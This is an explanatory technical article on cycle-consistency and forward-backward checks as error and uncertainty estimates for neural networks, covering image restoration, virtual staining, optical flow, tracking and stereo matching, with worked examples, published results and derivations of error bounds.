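# Cycle-consistency and forward-backward checks as uncertainty estimates for neural networks under distribution shift

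## What is a round-trip check, and what is it meant to catch?

A round-trip check tests a neural network's output without access to the correct answer. It maps the output back towards the input and measures how the result differs from the original input. For example, suppose a network sharpens a photograph blurred by camera movement. The user has no sharp original to compare with the output, but knows how the camera moved, so they can apply the same blur to the output and compare the result with the input photograph. If the two differ, either the sharpened picture does not match the scene, or the photograph contains something the blur does not explain, such as noise.

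Researchers also call a round-trip check a cycle-consistency check or a forward-backward check. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cycle Consistency-based Uncertainty Quantification of Neural Networks in Inverse Imaging Problems*, applied it to networks that deblur or enlarge images. The method is appealing partly because it works on a trained network without changing its design or training.

### The quantities

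Write $x$ for the input, $g$ for the network and $y_0 = g(x)$ for its prediction. The correct answer is $y$. The return path $r$ is whatever carries the prediction back towards the input, giving a rebuilt input $x_1 = r(y_0)$. Running the network again on the rebuilt input gives a second prediction, $y_1 = g(x_1)$. Three distances matter:

- the input-side round-trip error, $d_x = \|x_1 - x\|$, between the original input and the rebuilt one;
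- the output-side round-trip error, $d_y = \|y_1 - y_0\|$, between the first prediction and the second;
- the true error, $e = \|y_0 - y\|$, between the prediction and the correct answer.

Computing $e$ requires the correct answer, which a user doesn't have when the model is in use. The user can still compute $d_x$ and $d_y$ for any input, and the hope is that one of them can stand in for $e$.

The two round-trip errors can differ. Suppose a sensor records half the true brightness of a lamp, so $r$ halves its input, and a network has learned to double the readings. No lamp in the training data was brighter than 100, and the network never outputs more than that. A lamp of brightness 140 gives a reading of 70, for which the network outputs 100. Applying $r$ to that output gives 50, and running the network on 50 gives 100 again. So $d_x = |70 - 50| = 20$ and $d_y = |100 - 100| = 0$, while the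 true error is $|140 - 100| = 40$. Papers may use "cycle consistency" to mean either round-trip error.

Noise also affects $d_x$ and $d_y$ differently. If the input is $x = r(y) + n$, where $n$ is the measurement noise, a perfect prediction still leaves $d_x = \|n\|$, and it leaves $d_y = 0$ only if the network also inverts the noiseless measurement exactly. The round trip can be repeated, with $x_n = r(y_{n-1})$ and $y_n = g(x_n)$. Huang and colleagues (2023) did this for three to five rounds and fitted a curve to the successive differences. They kept $d_x$ out of the fit, as a separate measure, because the noise in the original input enters it directly.

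### What can serve as the return path

In imaging, the return path is often a known physical process. A forward model describes how a true image becomes a measurement, and the network is meant to undo it. For the sharpened photograph, the forward model is the blur. For a network that enlarges images fourfold, it can simply average blocks of pixels to shrink the image again. The check requires knowing the forward model, and the exact blur of a photograph taken in the field may be unknown.

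When no formula can reverse what a network does, a second trained network can provide the return path. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology*. Pathologists dye thin slices of tissue to make cells visible, and "virtual staining" networks produce the dyed image from a picture of the undyed tissue's natural fluorescence. To test such networks, they used a second network that turns stained images back into fluorescence images. They made the round trip five times and gave the resulting series of images to a classifier, which accepts or rejects the stain. Oh, Falahkheirkhah and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* that repeated translation takes time and that a reverse network must be trained wherever none exists.

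A network that compares two inputs can be run in both directions. Given two video frames, a motion network estimates where each point in the first frame has moved to in the second. If the frames are swapped, the same network estimates the motion back, which should return each point to where it started.

The word "forward" means different things in different fields. In imaging, it refers to the physical process that turns the true image into a measurement. The network runs in the opposite direction, so the forward model is the return leg of the check. In video, "forward" means forward in time, which is usually the direction of the network's first run. In image translation, a "forward cycle" is a whole loop that starts in the first of two image collections.

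### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

The check is meant for cases of distribution shift, where the data a network receives in use differs from the data it was trained on. The measurement may change, as when a deblurring network trained on noise-free pictures receives pictures with random black and white specks. The subject may also change, as when a network tuned to enlarge anime drawings receives microscope images or human faces. For classifiers, researchers distinguish covariate shift, which leaves the correct label unchanged, from semantic shift, which introduces a class that was absent from training.

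A classifier reports a confidence with each answer, usually the highest probability it assigns to any class. These probabilities sum to one over the classes in the training set, whatever the input is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier that receives an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier can assign a very high probability to "cat", because its confidence measures how strongly it favors one known class over the other.

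Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a version of this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their theorem covers networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. If an input to such a network is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the network's confidence approaches 100% for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights. This happens because the network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear (plus a constant) within each. The scaled input eventually stays in one region, where every class score changes in a straight line and the gap between the top score and the others widens without limit. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a ceiling, so the evidence for images has to come from measurement.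 Li and colleagues tested 14 models on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

Many image-restoration networks output a picture with no measure of confidence. They can also hallucinate, which means producing plausible content that is false or that the input does not support. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors (2025)* identifies this as a risk in CT reconstruction when the scanned object differs from the model's training images.

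### Unfamiliar, wrong, and how wrong

A round-trip error can be used for three tasks, and papers often switch between them without warning. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input came from a distribution other than the training one. Error detection means deciding whether the prediction is wrong, for example whether $e$ exceeds some tolerance. Error-size estimation means estimating the value of $e$.

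Oh and colleagues write that being out of distribution (OOD) is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for hallucination. When they fed their staining networks deliberately shifted tissue images, quality fell only marginally and few samples failed. In the 2024 staining work of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, a network left several cell nuclei out of its images of ordinary kidney tissue, the organ it had trained on, and pathologists accepted the images as properly stained. Huang and colleagues had stopped that network's training early to produce failures, but a fully trained network can also fail on familiar input, for example when two different stained images would fit the same fluorescence picture equally well.

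Researchers who study runtime monitors, the components that screen a network's predictions during use, have made the same argument for some years. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, proposed judging monitors by the wrong predictions they discard and called this out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown? (2024)* adopts that standard and adds that the training set, which is in-distribution by definition, usually contains examples the classifier gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning (2026)* treats out-of-distribution detection as at best a rough proxy for model error.

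The choice can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. A deblurring network processes six photographs. An output counts as wrong if its true error is above 10, and the check raises an alarm if $d_x$ is above 5.

| Photograph | Input | True error $e$ | Output | $d_x$ | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | familiar | 4 | right | 2 | no |
| B | familiar | 6 | right | 3 | no |
| C | familiar | 15 | wrong | 1 | no |
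| D | unfamiliar | 5 | right | 6 | yes |
| E | unfamiliar | 12 | wrong | 8 | yes |
| F | unfamiliar | 40 | wrong | 9 | yes |

Photograph C is a false acceptance, a wrong prediction that passes the check, and D is a false alarm, a correct prediction that the check flags. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Raising it to 7 would remove the false alarm. Catching C would require a threshold below 1, which would flag every photograph.

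Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to grade a score without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases flagged as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that the score ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If wrong outputs are the bad cases, the table has three wrong and three right photographs, which makes nine pairs. E and F each rank above all three right ones and C ranks above none, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. If unfamiliar inputs are the bad cases instead, D, E and F rank above A, B and C in all nine pairs, so the AUROC is 1.

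The same six numbers are therefore a perfect OOD detector but a poor error detector. After experiments on standard datasets, Guérin and colleagues warn that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on OOD detection does not identify the one that catches errors best.

A good ranking also doesn't give the size of the error. E and F have nearly equal round-trip errors, 8 and 9, but their true errors are 12 and 40. AUROC depends only on order, so multiplying every score by a thousand would leave it unchanged. Claims about size need a different test, such as measuring how closely predicted errors follow true errors on images with known answers.

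The meaning of "OOD" varies between experiments. In the 2023 deblurring experiment by Huang and colleagues, an input counts as OOD if its noise exceeds a set level, which they chose because outputs below it look almost the same as those from noiseless inputs. This makes detecting OOD inputs closer to detecting errors. In their image enlargement experiment, they label inputs by subject (anime, faces or microscopy), regardless of the quality of each output. The paper also fits a model to predict $e$ itself, which is the third job.

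### From a test to a training loss, and back to a test

The round trip began as a way to test a result. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) describes forward-backward consistency as a standard trick in visual tracking for decades, and mentions human translators who check a text by translating it back. The paper's own method, CycleGAN, makes round-trip consistency part of the network's training objective.

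CycleGAN learns to turn, say, horses into zebras from two separate piles of photographs, with no horse matched to any zebra. Each of its two translation networks trains against a discriminator, a further network that learns to tell translated images from real ones. That pressure makes the outputs look like zebras as a group. It does not tie a particular zebra to a particular horse, and a network could satisfy it while shuffling the pairs at random. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss. With $g$ for the network from horses to zebras and $r$ for the network back, it is

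$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|r(g(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\,\|g(r(y)) - y\|_1 ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute pixel differences. Training minimises this, multiplied by a weight of 10, together with the two discriminator terms. The first part is the average input-side round-trip error. The second looks like the output-side error but starts from a real zebra photograph $y$, where $d_y$ starts from the network's own prediction $y_0$. At no point does the true error $e$ enter, because without matched pairs there is no correct answer to measure against.

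Zhu and colleagues credit earlier work with using a cycle loss to train networks. *CycleDiff* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) still uses this loss, in a translator based on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The 2023 and 2024 imaging papers use the round trip as a test again, this time of trained networks.

When a network has not been trained for round-trip consistency, nothing has forced the two quantities in the check to agree, so their agreement carries some information. A network trained for consistency tends to pass the check, and it is unclear how much passing then indicates about accuracy. Diaw, De Pascuale and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Cycle-Consistent and Uncertainty-Aware Neural Surrogates for Tokamak Edge Plasmas*. Their network replaces a slow simulation of the plasma at the edge of a fusion reactor. It predicts maps of temperature,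 density and flow from five control settings, and a second network recovers the settings from the maps. They retrained the pair with increasing weight on a cycle loss and scored how closely the recovered settings matched the originals, with 1 being perfect. With no cycle loss, the score was 0.585 and the error of the predicted maps on unseen simulations was 0.0288. At a weight of 0.1, the score was 0.975 and the error 0.0287. At the highest weight, 0.5, they were 0.989 and 0.0266. Consistency became nearly perfect but accuracy hardly changed, and some of the small difference may be variation between training runs.

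Diaw and colleagues use a different loop as a check after training. It starts from a map, searches for the settings whose predicted map matches it best, and then reports the remaining mismatch. The search minimises nearly the same quantity, so a low mismatch mostly means that the search succeeded. Different settings can produce similar maps, and Diaw and colleagues caution that a good reconstruction does not guarantee the right settings. They could report the accuracy of the recovered settings separately because their test maps came from simulations with known settings. For a map measured on a real reactor, some of those settings are unknown, so the mismatch may be the only check available.

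## How do forward-backward checks work in optical flow, tracking and stereo matching?

Optical flow is the apparent motion of every pixel from one video frame to the next. A flow network takes two frames and outputs a vector for each pixel of the first, giving its horizontal and vertical displacement. Stereo matching is similar, but it compares two photographs taken at the same moment by side-by-side cameras and finds how far each point shifts between them. Near objects shift more than far ones, so the shift gives each point's distance from the cameras.

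Correct answers for real footage are hard to obtain in both fields, so a test that doesn't need them is attractive. In both tasks, the same method can also produce the backward estimate by running again with the two images swapped.

### Following a pixel there and back

The forward flow $w_f$ maps a pixel at position $p$ in the first frame to a landing point, $p + w_f$, in the second frame. The network then runs again with the frames swapped, and the test samples the backward flow at the landing point. Sampling it at $p$ instead would give the motion of whatever occupies $p$ in the second frame, which may be a different object. The landing point usually falls between pixels, so the software interpolates the backward flow from the nearest ones.

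The backward flow at the landing point is $w_b$. The sum $w_f + w_b$ is the gap between where the pixel started and where it came back, and it is zero if both flows are right. If the pixel's position is the input, the length of this gap is the input-side round-trip error. The true error is the distance between $w_f$ and the pixel's real motion.

Lai, Tsai and Chiu (2019), in *Bridging Stereo Matching and Optical Flow via Spatiotemporal Correspondence*, accept a pixel as consistent if

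$$|w_f + w_b|^2 < \alpha_1\left(|w_f|^2 + |w_b|^2\right) + \alpha_2 ,$$

with $\alpha_1 = 0.01$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.5$. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *SelFlow*, use the same formula and the same $\alpha_1$, but set $\alpha_2$ to 0.05.

Suppose the forward flow is (4, 0) and the backward flow is (−3.4, 0.2). Their sum is (0.6, 0.2), which has a squared length of 0.40. With $\alpha_2 = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.01 × (16 + 11.6) + 0.5 = 0.776, so the pixel passes. If the backward flow is (−2.8, 0.2) instead, the squared length rises to 1.48 and the threshold falls slightly to 0.739, so the pixel fails. The failure doesn't show which flow is wrong. The forward flow could be exactly right and the backward flow off by about 1.2 pixels.

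The choice of $\alpha_2$ matters mostly for slow pixels. With Liu and colleagues' value, the threshold in the first example drops to 0.326, and the pixel that passed now fails. A pixel that hardly moves can return up to 0.22 pixels from its start with their value and still pass, compared with 0.71 pixels with the other. For fast pixels, the $\alpha_1$ term dominates, and the tolerance grows to about 14% of the distance travelled. A pixel that moved 50 pixels can return 7 pixels from its start and pass under either setting.

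### When the pixel has disappeared

A pixel can fail the test even when its predicted flow is correct. Suppose a car covers pixels 0 to 5 of one image row and moves 6 pixels to the right in front of a wall. A point on the wall at pixel 10 is visible in the first frame, but the car hides it in the second. The wall has not moved, so the correct flow is (0, 0), and suppose the network predicts that. Pixel 10 of the second frame now shows part of the car, where the backward flow is (−6, 0). The two flows add up to (−6, 0), which has a squared length of 36, so the pixel fails the test by a wide margin, as the threshold is 0.86.

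This is occlusion, and many flow papers use the test mainly to find it. Lai et al. and Liu et al. both train their networks without ground-truth flow. They rebuild the first frame by taking colors from the second frame along the estimated flow, and penalize the difference from the real first frame. A pixel hidden in the second frame has no correct color there, so penalizing it would teach the network a wrong match. Both therefore treat every pixel that fails the test as occluded and leave it out of the penalty.

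Liu and colleagues also use the flow at pixels that pass the check as training labels. They cover small patches of the second frame with random noise, which hides some of these pixels, and train a second network to reproduce the first network's flow there. A wrong flow that passes the check can therefore become a training label. However, the method was among the most accurate unsupervised ones of its time, which suggests that most of the labels were good enough.

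Whether an alarm at an occluded pixel is false depends on how the flow is used. Neoral, Šerých and Matas (2023) point out in *MFT* that flow networks are typically trained to predict a point's true motion even when it is hidden in the second frame. For someone who wants the motion between two frames, the flow (0, 0) in the example is correct and the alarm is false. But a tracker that continues from pixel 10 will follow the car from then on, so the alarm is useful for tracking.

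*MirrorFlow* (Hur and Roth, 2017) separates the two causes of failure. It treats a mistake as an estimation error, and an occlusion as a result of the motion in the scene and evidence about that motion. It also uses a second clue. If a pixel in the first frame is hidden in the second, no backward flow should lead to it. In the example, the car's pixels in the second frame all lead back to pixels 0 to 5, and the visible wall pixels lead back to their own positions. Nothing leads to pixel 10, which is consistent with an occlusion. If a backward flow did lead there, a bad match would be more likely. This clue also depends on estimated flow, so it fails where the backward flow is wrong.

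### From two frames to a whole track

A tracker follows a chosen point or object through many frames, and its small errors can add up until it drifts onto something else. Kalal, Mikolajczyk and Matas proposed a forward-backward error for tracks in 2010, which Safa, Aman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Benchmarking Online Object Trackers for Underwater Robot Position Locking Applications*. The tracker follows a point from frame $t$ to frame $t+k$, then back from its final position to frame $t$. The error is the distance between the original point and the recovered one.

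The MedianFlow tracker uses this error to follow an object inside a box. It places a set of points in the box, tracks them to the next frame with optical flow, tracks them back, and discards the 50% with the largest errors. It then moves the box by the median motion of the remaining points. To resize the box, it compares the distance between each pair of points in the two frames. If a typical pair was 40 pixels apart and is now 44, the box grows by 10%.

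Discarding the worst half of the points avoids having to choose a threshold, but it makes the filter purely relative, so the tracker keeps half the points whether all of them are right or all are wrong. The median adds some protection, since a minority of bad points among those kept cannot move it far.

*Investigating the trackability of landmarks in NBI and WLI* (Gerli et al., 2026) uses the forward-backward error to compare how easily endoscope videos of the larynx can be tracked under ordinary white light and under narrow-band light, which makes blood vessels stand out. The stronger vessel pattern could help a tracker, but the altered appearance could also hurt it. Gerli and colleagues cut 61 videos from 39 patients into clips of 2, 4 and 6 seconds. In the first frame of each clip, they outlined the vocal folds or an area of tissue with prominent vessels, and filled the outline with small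 boxes to track.

They ran two learned point trackers, CoTracker3 and TrackOnR, and an older box tracker, CSRT, forward and backward through each clip. They measured error as the distance between the two paths in each frame, averaged over all frames except the last, where the backward path starts and the distance is zero by definition. The table gives the average error in pixels and its standard deviation across videos.

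| Region | Tracker | Narrow-band light | White light | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocal folds | CoTracker3 | 4.22 ± 2.59 | 7.33 ± 7.87 | 0.013 |
| Vocal folds | TrackOnR | 3.81 ± 2.89 | 8.06 ± 18.36 | 0.084 |
| Vocal folds | CSRT | 157.13 ± 116.26 | 226.45 ± 145.04 | 0.013 |
| Vessel area | CoTracker3 | 4.91 ± 11.43 | 16.68 ± 47.33 | 0.123 |
| Vessel area | TrackOnR | 2.62 ± 2.84 | 23.86 ± 101.72 | 0.159 |
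| Vessel area | CSRT | 298.60 ± 164.27 | 312.32 ± 198.95 | 0.395 |

Narrow-band light gave the lower average in all six comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. For the two learned trackers in the vessel area under white light, the standard deviation is several times the average, so a few videos probably account for much of their difference between white and narrow-band light. Below and colleagues also counted failures, where the box at the end of the round trip did not overlap the original box. The learned trackers failed in at most 4.6% of cases in any condition, while CSRT failed in 61% to 83%.

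These failure rates apply to selected footage. Below and colleagues excluded segments with heavy blur or rapid motion such as coughing, and evaluated a region only if it was fully visible in the clip's last frame. The backward run starts in that frame, so this rule removes one of the main causes of a large error.

The study has no hand-marked positions to compare with, and it cautions that a low error shows self-consistency, not necessarily anatomical correctness. For example, a tracker that reported the same image position in every frame, however the tissue moved, would have a forward-backward error of exactly zero. The results are therefore stronger evidence of how consistently these trackers behave under each light than of how accurately they follow the tissue.

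### Left-right consistency in stereo

In stereo matching, a point's disparity is its horizontal shift between the two images. Software first aligns the images so that each point lies on the same row in both, and the algorithm only has to search along that row. If a point at column 120 of the left image has a disparity of 20, its match is at column 100 of the right image. The check compares this disparity with the one the algorithm found for that right-image pixel when matching from right to left. A value of 20 is consistent, and a value of 26 gives a mismatch of 6.

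In stereo matching, unlike with the endoscopy videos, researchers have measured how well the check finds wrong answers. *On the confidence of stereo matching in a deep-learning era* (Poggi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared it with dozens of other confidence measures on five datasets with known distances: one of synthetic driving scenes, two of real driving scenes (KITTI 2012 and 2015), and two smaller real collections, Middlebury and ETH3D. The disparities came from four conventional algorithms and one deep network, GANet. Each conventional algorithm compares patches using either Census or a small neural network, MCCNN, and pools the results using either CBCA or SGM. CBCA pools over a local neighborhood and gives noisy output, while SGM works along whole lines of the image and gives smoother output.

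To compute their score, they sort the pixels from most to least confident, add them in that order, and record the error rate among the pixels added so far. The score is 100 times the area under this curve, and lower is better, unlike with AUROC. A random order scores the same as the overall error rate in percent. Even a perfect order scores above zero, because the wrong pixels are still added at the end. The table shows the scores on KITTI 2015, along with the overall rank of left-right consistency among the hand-made measures, which are fixed formulas with no training.

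| Algorithm | Rank | Random order | Left-right consistency | Top-ranked hand-made measure | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census-CBCA | 31 of 47 | 22.28 | 11.35 | 6.45 | 3.40 |
| MCCNN-CBCA | 32 of 47 | 16.93 | 9.24 | 4.88 | 2.16 |
| Census-SGM | 37 of 49 | 9.00 | 5.57 | 1.92 | 0.74 |
| MCCNN-SGM | 38 of 49 | 6.03 | 4.08 | 1.58 | 0.44 |
| GANet | 32 of 47 | 10.02 | 8.09 | 4.33 | 0.85 |

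Left-right consistency always beat a random ordering but never ranked near the top. It was least useful with GANet, the only deep network in the comparison, where it covered 21% of the distance from a random ordering to a perfect one. It covered 35% with MCCNN-SGM and 58% with Census-CBCA.

One likely reason for the low ranks is that the score is coarse. Poggi and colleagues choose each disparity from a list of candidates, so the two directions agree exactly in many pixels. Those pixels all get the same confidence, so the measure cannot separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Measures that combine consistency with the quality of the match did better. One of them, which divides the margin between the best and second-best match by the difference between the left and right matching costs, ranked between 5th and 19th.

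With GANet, the best hand-made measure was the strength of the network's best match, which is a form of network confidence. Poggi and colleagues suggest that the best match is weaker where the network is less certain. This measure was much more informative than the round-trip check, although a network's confidence can be misleading on unfamiliar input.

GANet was trained only on synthetic scenes, so its results also show how these confidence measures behave under distribution shift. Left-right consistency covered 20% to 21% of the distance from random to perfect on the synthetic test set and both KITTI sets, but only 14% on Middlebury and 10% on ETH3D. The strength of the best match covered 62% to 74% on all five. The change of domain may not explain the whole drop in left-right consistency, because the error threshold was also stricter on Middlebury and ETH3D, at 1 pixel instead of the 3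 pixels used on the driving sets.

Poggi and colleagues also tested learned measures, which are classifiers or small networks trained on stereo pairs with known answers to predict which pixels are wrong. A change in the data can hurt these more than hand-made measures. The researchers trained each one on 22 synthetic pairs and tested it on real images. With MCCNN-SGM, the learned measures still performed fairly well. Of the 24, 22 beat left-right consistency on all four real datasets, although none beat the best hand-made measure on KITTI 2012.

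The learned measures did less well with GANet. On synthetic test scenes, all 23 easily beat left-right consistency, with the worst scoring 8.91 against 13.53. On Middlebury, 10 of the 23 did worse than left-right consistency, and two did worse than a random order. Poggi and colleagues also saw clear drops in performance when they moved measures between the real driving scenes and the other two real collections. They attribute these drops to the different geometry of the scenes, which mattered more than the change from synthetic to real images.

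A learned measure can take the right-hand disparity map as an extra input, which may help it transfer. With MCCNN-SGM, one such network, which compares patches from both maps, ranked 23rd of 24 on synthetic scenes but first on real ones. Poggi and colleagues attribute this to the information in the right-hand map. The network rose in the ranking with all five algorithms. A close variant that uses the same two maps but normalizes them differently rose with three algorithms and fell with two, so the extra map cannot fully explain the improvement.

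### Training a network to predict its own error

Flow researchers have built learned measures into the flow network itself. Neoral and colleagues took RAFT, an existing flow network, left its weights unchanged, and added two small networks that read its internal matching scores. One predicts whether a pixel is occluded, and was right for 96% of pixels on held-out scenes from Sintel, a set of animated film clips. The other predicts the uncertainty $\sigma^2$ of the flow by minimizing

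$$\frac{\ell}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty that grows with the distance between the predicted and the correct flow. A large $\sigma^2$ shrinks the first term but raises the second. If $\ell$ is 4, the total is 2.0 for $\sigma^2 = 1$, 1.19 for $\sigma^2 = 4$, and 1.51 for $\sigma^2 = 16$. The minimum is always at $\sigma^2 = \ell$, so the network learns to output the size of error it should expect. That makes it an error-size estimate by design, while a forward-backward mismatch only measures disagreement between two runs.

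Their tracker, MFT, uses these outputs to choose between routes through a video. It can reach the current frame from the previous one, from frames 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 steps back, or directly from the first. It adds up the uncertainties along each route, treating them as independent, and for each pixel takes the least uncertain route on which the point is visible. This requires no backward run, but the two added networks need correct answers for training, which came from computer-generated scenes. On real footage they therefore face a distribution shift, as the learned stereo measures did.

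A flow method can also estimate uncertainty from its own model, without separate training. Older methods find the flow by minimizing an energy, a sum of penalties for color differences between matched pixels and for abrupt changes in flow between neighboring pixels. In *ProbFlow*, Wannenwetsch, Keuper and Roth (2017) turn this energy into a probability distribution over flows, in which low-energy flows are more probable. They approximate the distribution with a separate bell curve at each pixel, and use the curve's center as the flow and its spread as the uncertainty. A pixel on a blank wall gets a wide curve because many flows fit it about equally well. They report that this uncertainty outperformed existing measures that assess a flow after it has been computed.

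### Matches that are wrong in both directions

Repeated texture produces wrong matches that pass the check. If a fence has identical posts 10 pixels apart and the camera's movement shifts it 12 pixels to the right, that shift looks exactly like a shift of 2 except near the ends of the fence. A network biased toward small motions will predict 2, and with the frames swapped it will predict −2. The two flows add up to zero, so the pixel passes at any threshold despite an error of 10 pixels.

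The two runs agree because they are not independent. They use the same two images, and usually the same network with the same biases, so an ambiguity that causes an error in one run tends to cause the mirror-image error in the other. Textureless surfaces carry a similar risk. Wannenwetsch and colleagues list them among the places where flow estimation goes wrong, and a method that fills them in smoothly from their surroundings can produce forward and backward errors that agree with each other.

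The matching scores may still show the ambiguity. A stereo algorithm computes a cost for every candidate disparity, and on the fence these costs have two equally low minima, at 2 and 12. The peak ratio compares the two lowest minima, so it would detect the ambiguity that the round trip misses. It ranked between 3rd and 12th with the four conventional algorithms, but last with GANet, where it did worse than a random order on the synthetic scenes. Poggi and colleagues think this happened because GANet's training pushes its scores towards a single peak. If so, the second-lowest minimum may no longer represent a real alternative match.

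A measure that looks for repeated texture directly also did poorly, finishing last or close to last with all five algorithms. It matches each image against itself to find pixels that have lookalikes on the same row. A repeated pattern makes a wrong match possible, but the algorithm may still find the right one.

A common procedure is to run the check, delete the flows that fail, and fill the gaps from neighboring flows that passed. Hur and Roth warn that wrong matches can pass the check and then spread to the surrounding area when the gaps are filled.

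### Building consistency into the objective

Hur and Roth address this by estimating both flows and both occlusion maps together. Their method, which involves no learning, searches for the combination with the lowest total penalty. The total includes penalties for color mismatch between matched pixels, abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, and violations of the rule that no pixel in the other image should map to an occluded pixel. It also includes the forward-backward error, but only where both the pixel and its match are visible.

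The search has already pushed each pixel either to agree in both directions or to count as occluded, so running the check on the finished result mostly confirms that the search worked, as in the plasma study by Diaw and colleagues.

The method could also make the consistency penalty vanish everywhere by marking every pixel as occluded. Hur and Roth prevent this by adding a fixed penalty for each occluded pixel. They also cap the consistency penalty, so a pixel with strong image evidence can remain inconsistent. They regard a separate check afterwards as unnecessary and point out that theirs was then the most accurate two-frame method on the KITTI benchmark, which scores flows against known answers. That is good evidence that consistency helps to estimate flow. It doesn't make the check usable again as a warning of errors in a particular image, and the color term doesn't help with the fence,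 where the wrong match has the right colors.

Lai and colleagues instead use consistency as a training loss. They penalize the left-right mismatch for stereo pairs, but for video they use the forward-backward test only to mask occluded pixels. Because the loss applies only during training, nothing forces the trained network's two outputs to agree on a new pair of images, so a mismatch there can still reveal a problem. Hur and Roth's method, in contrast, minimizes the mismatch on every new pair, however unfamiliar the images are.

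## What does a small or large round-trip error prove about the prediction?

In optical flow, both legs of the round trip come from the same network, so they can contain matching mistakes. When the return leg is instead a known forward model, it doesn't depend on the network, and the check becomes simple enough to analyze mathematically. $F$ denotes this forward model and replaces $r$ here.

The input-side error is easier to interpret. A correct prediction leaves only the measurement noise in $d_x$. If this noise has a length of at most $\delta$, a $d_x$ above $\delta$ proves that the prediction is wrong, regardless of how the network works or how unfamiliar the image is. It also sets a minimum for the true error. If $F$ stretches the distance between two images by a factor of at most $K$, then $d_x \le Ke + \delta$, and therefore

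$$e \ge \frac{d_x - \delta}{K}.$$

This proof depends on $F$ and $\delta$ being correct. The round-trip error $d_x$ does not also set a maximum on the true error, because $F$ can turn two very different images into nearly the same measurement. A small $d_x$ can therefore occur with a large true error.

### Bounds on the output change

Huang and colleagues analyzed the output-side error, including the changes over repeated rounds. They write $\varepsilon_0$ for $y_0 - y$, so their $\|\varepsilon_0\|$ is the true error $e$. They make two assumptions:

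- Fixed points: $g(F(y)) = y$ for every true image $y$ in the set $Y$ of images the network should recover. If the forward model is a blur, the network perfectly sharpens any noiseless blurred image from this set.
- Limited stretch: near $y$, one pass through the cycle (first $F$, then $g$) multiplies the distance between any two images by a factor between $l$ and $L$.

The change in the first round trip is

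$$y_1 - y_0 = \left[g(F(y_0)) - y\right] - \left[y_0 - y\right].$$

The second bracket has length $e$. By the fixed-point assumption, the $y$ in the first bracket equals $g(F(y))$, so this bracket is the gap between what the cycle makes of $y_0$ and what it makes of $y$. Its length is between $le$ and $Le$. The whole change is therefore at most $(L+1)e$. Each further round multiplies the change by at most $L$, which gives the upper bound for round $n$:

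$$\|y_n - y_{n-1}\| \le (L+1)\,L^{n-1}\,e .$$

A lower bound requires that the two brackets cannot cancel out, which is certain only if their lengths differ. If $L$ is below 1, the first bracket is always the shorter one, and at least $(1-L)e$ remains. If $l$ is above 1, the first bracket is always the longer one, and at least $(l-1)e$ remains. Each later round multiplies the change by at least $l$, so

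$$\|y_n - y_{n-1}\| \ge \begin{cases}(1-L)\,l^{n-1}\,e & \text{if } L < 1,\\ (l-1)\,l^{n-1}\,e & \text{if } l > 1.\end{cases}$$

For example, if $L = 0.5$, the first change $d_y$ is between $0.5e$ and $1.5e$, so if $d_y$ is 3, the true error $e$ is between 2 and 6. Huang and colleagues use the exponential form of these bounds to justify fitting a curve to the successive changes.

### What the assumptions imply

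The two assumptions restrict each other in a way that the paper does not discuss. If two true images are close together, such as a photograph and a slightly brighter copy, the fixed-point assumption implies that the cycle returns both unchanged. The stretch factor for this pair is then exactly 1, so $l \le 1 \le L$. The lower bounds require $L$ below 1 or $l$ above 1, so neither applies unless $y$ is the only true image in its neighborhood. The upper bound still holds, so a large output change proves a true error of at least $d_y/(L+1)$, but a small output change does not prove that the error is small.

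Suppose a blurred and noisy photograph shows a number plate ending in 3, and the network outputs a sharp plate ending in 8. If the plate ending in 8 also belongs to $Y$, then blurring it and sharpening it again gives back the same plate, so $d_y$ is zero even though the prediction is wrong. The input-side error may not reveal the mistake either, because the two plates may differ by less than the noise once blurred.

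Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may miss hallucinations from advanced networks with photorealistic outputs. They suggest that a person, or a discriminator with prior knowledge of the objects, could find them. That would help with some errors but not with the number plate. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes between artifacts that a viewer can often identify from the output alone and details that look plausible but disagree with the true image. It assesses the plausible details by comparing them with the true image, which a user doesn't have.

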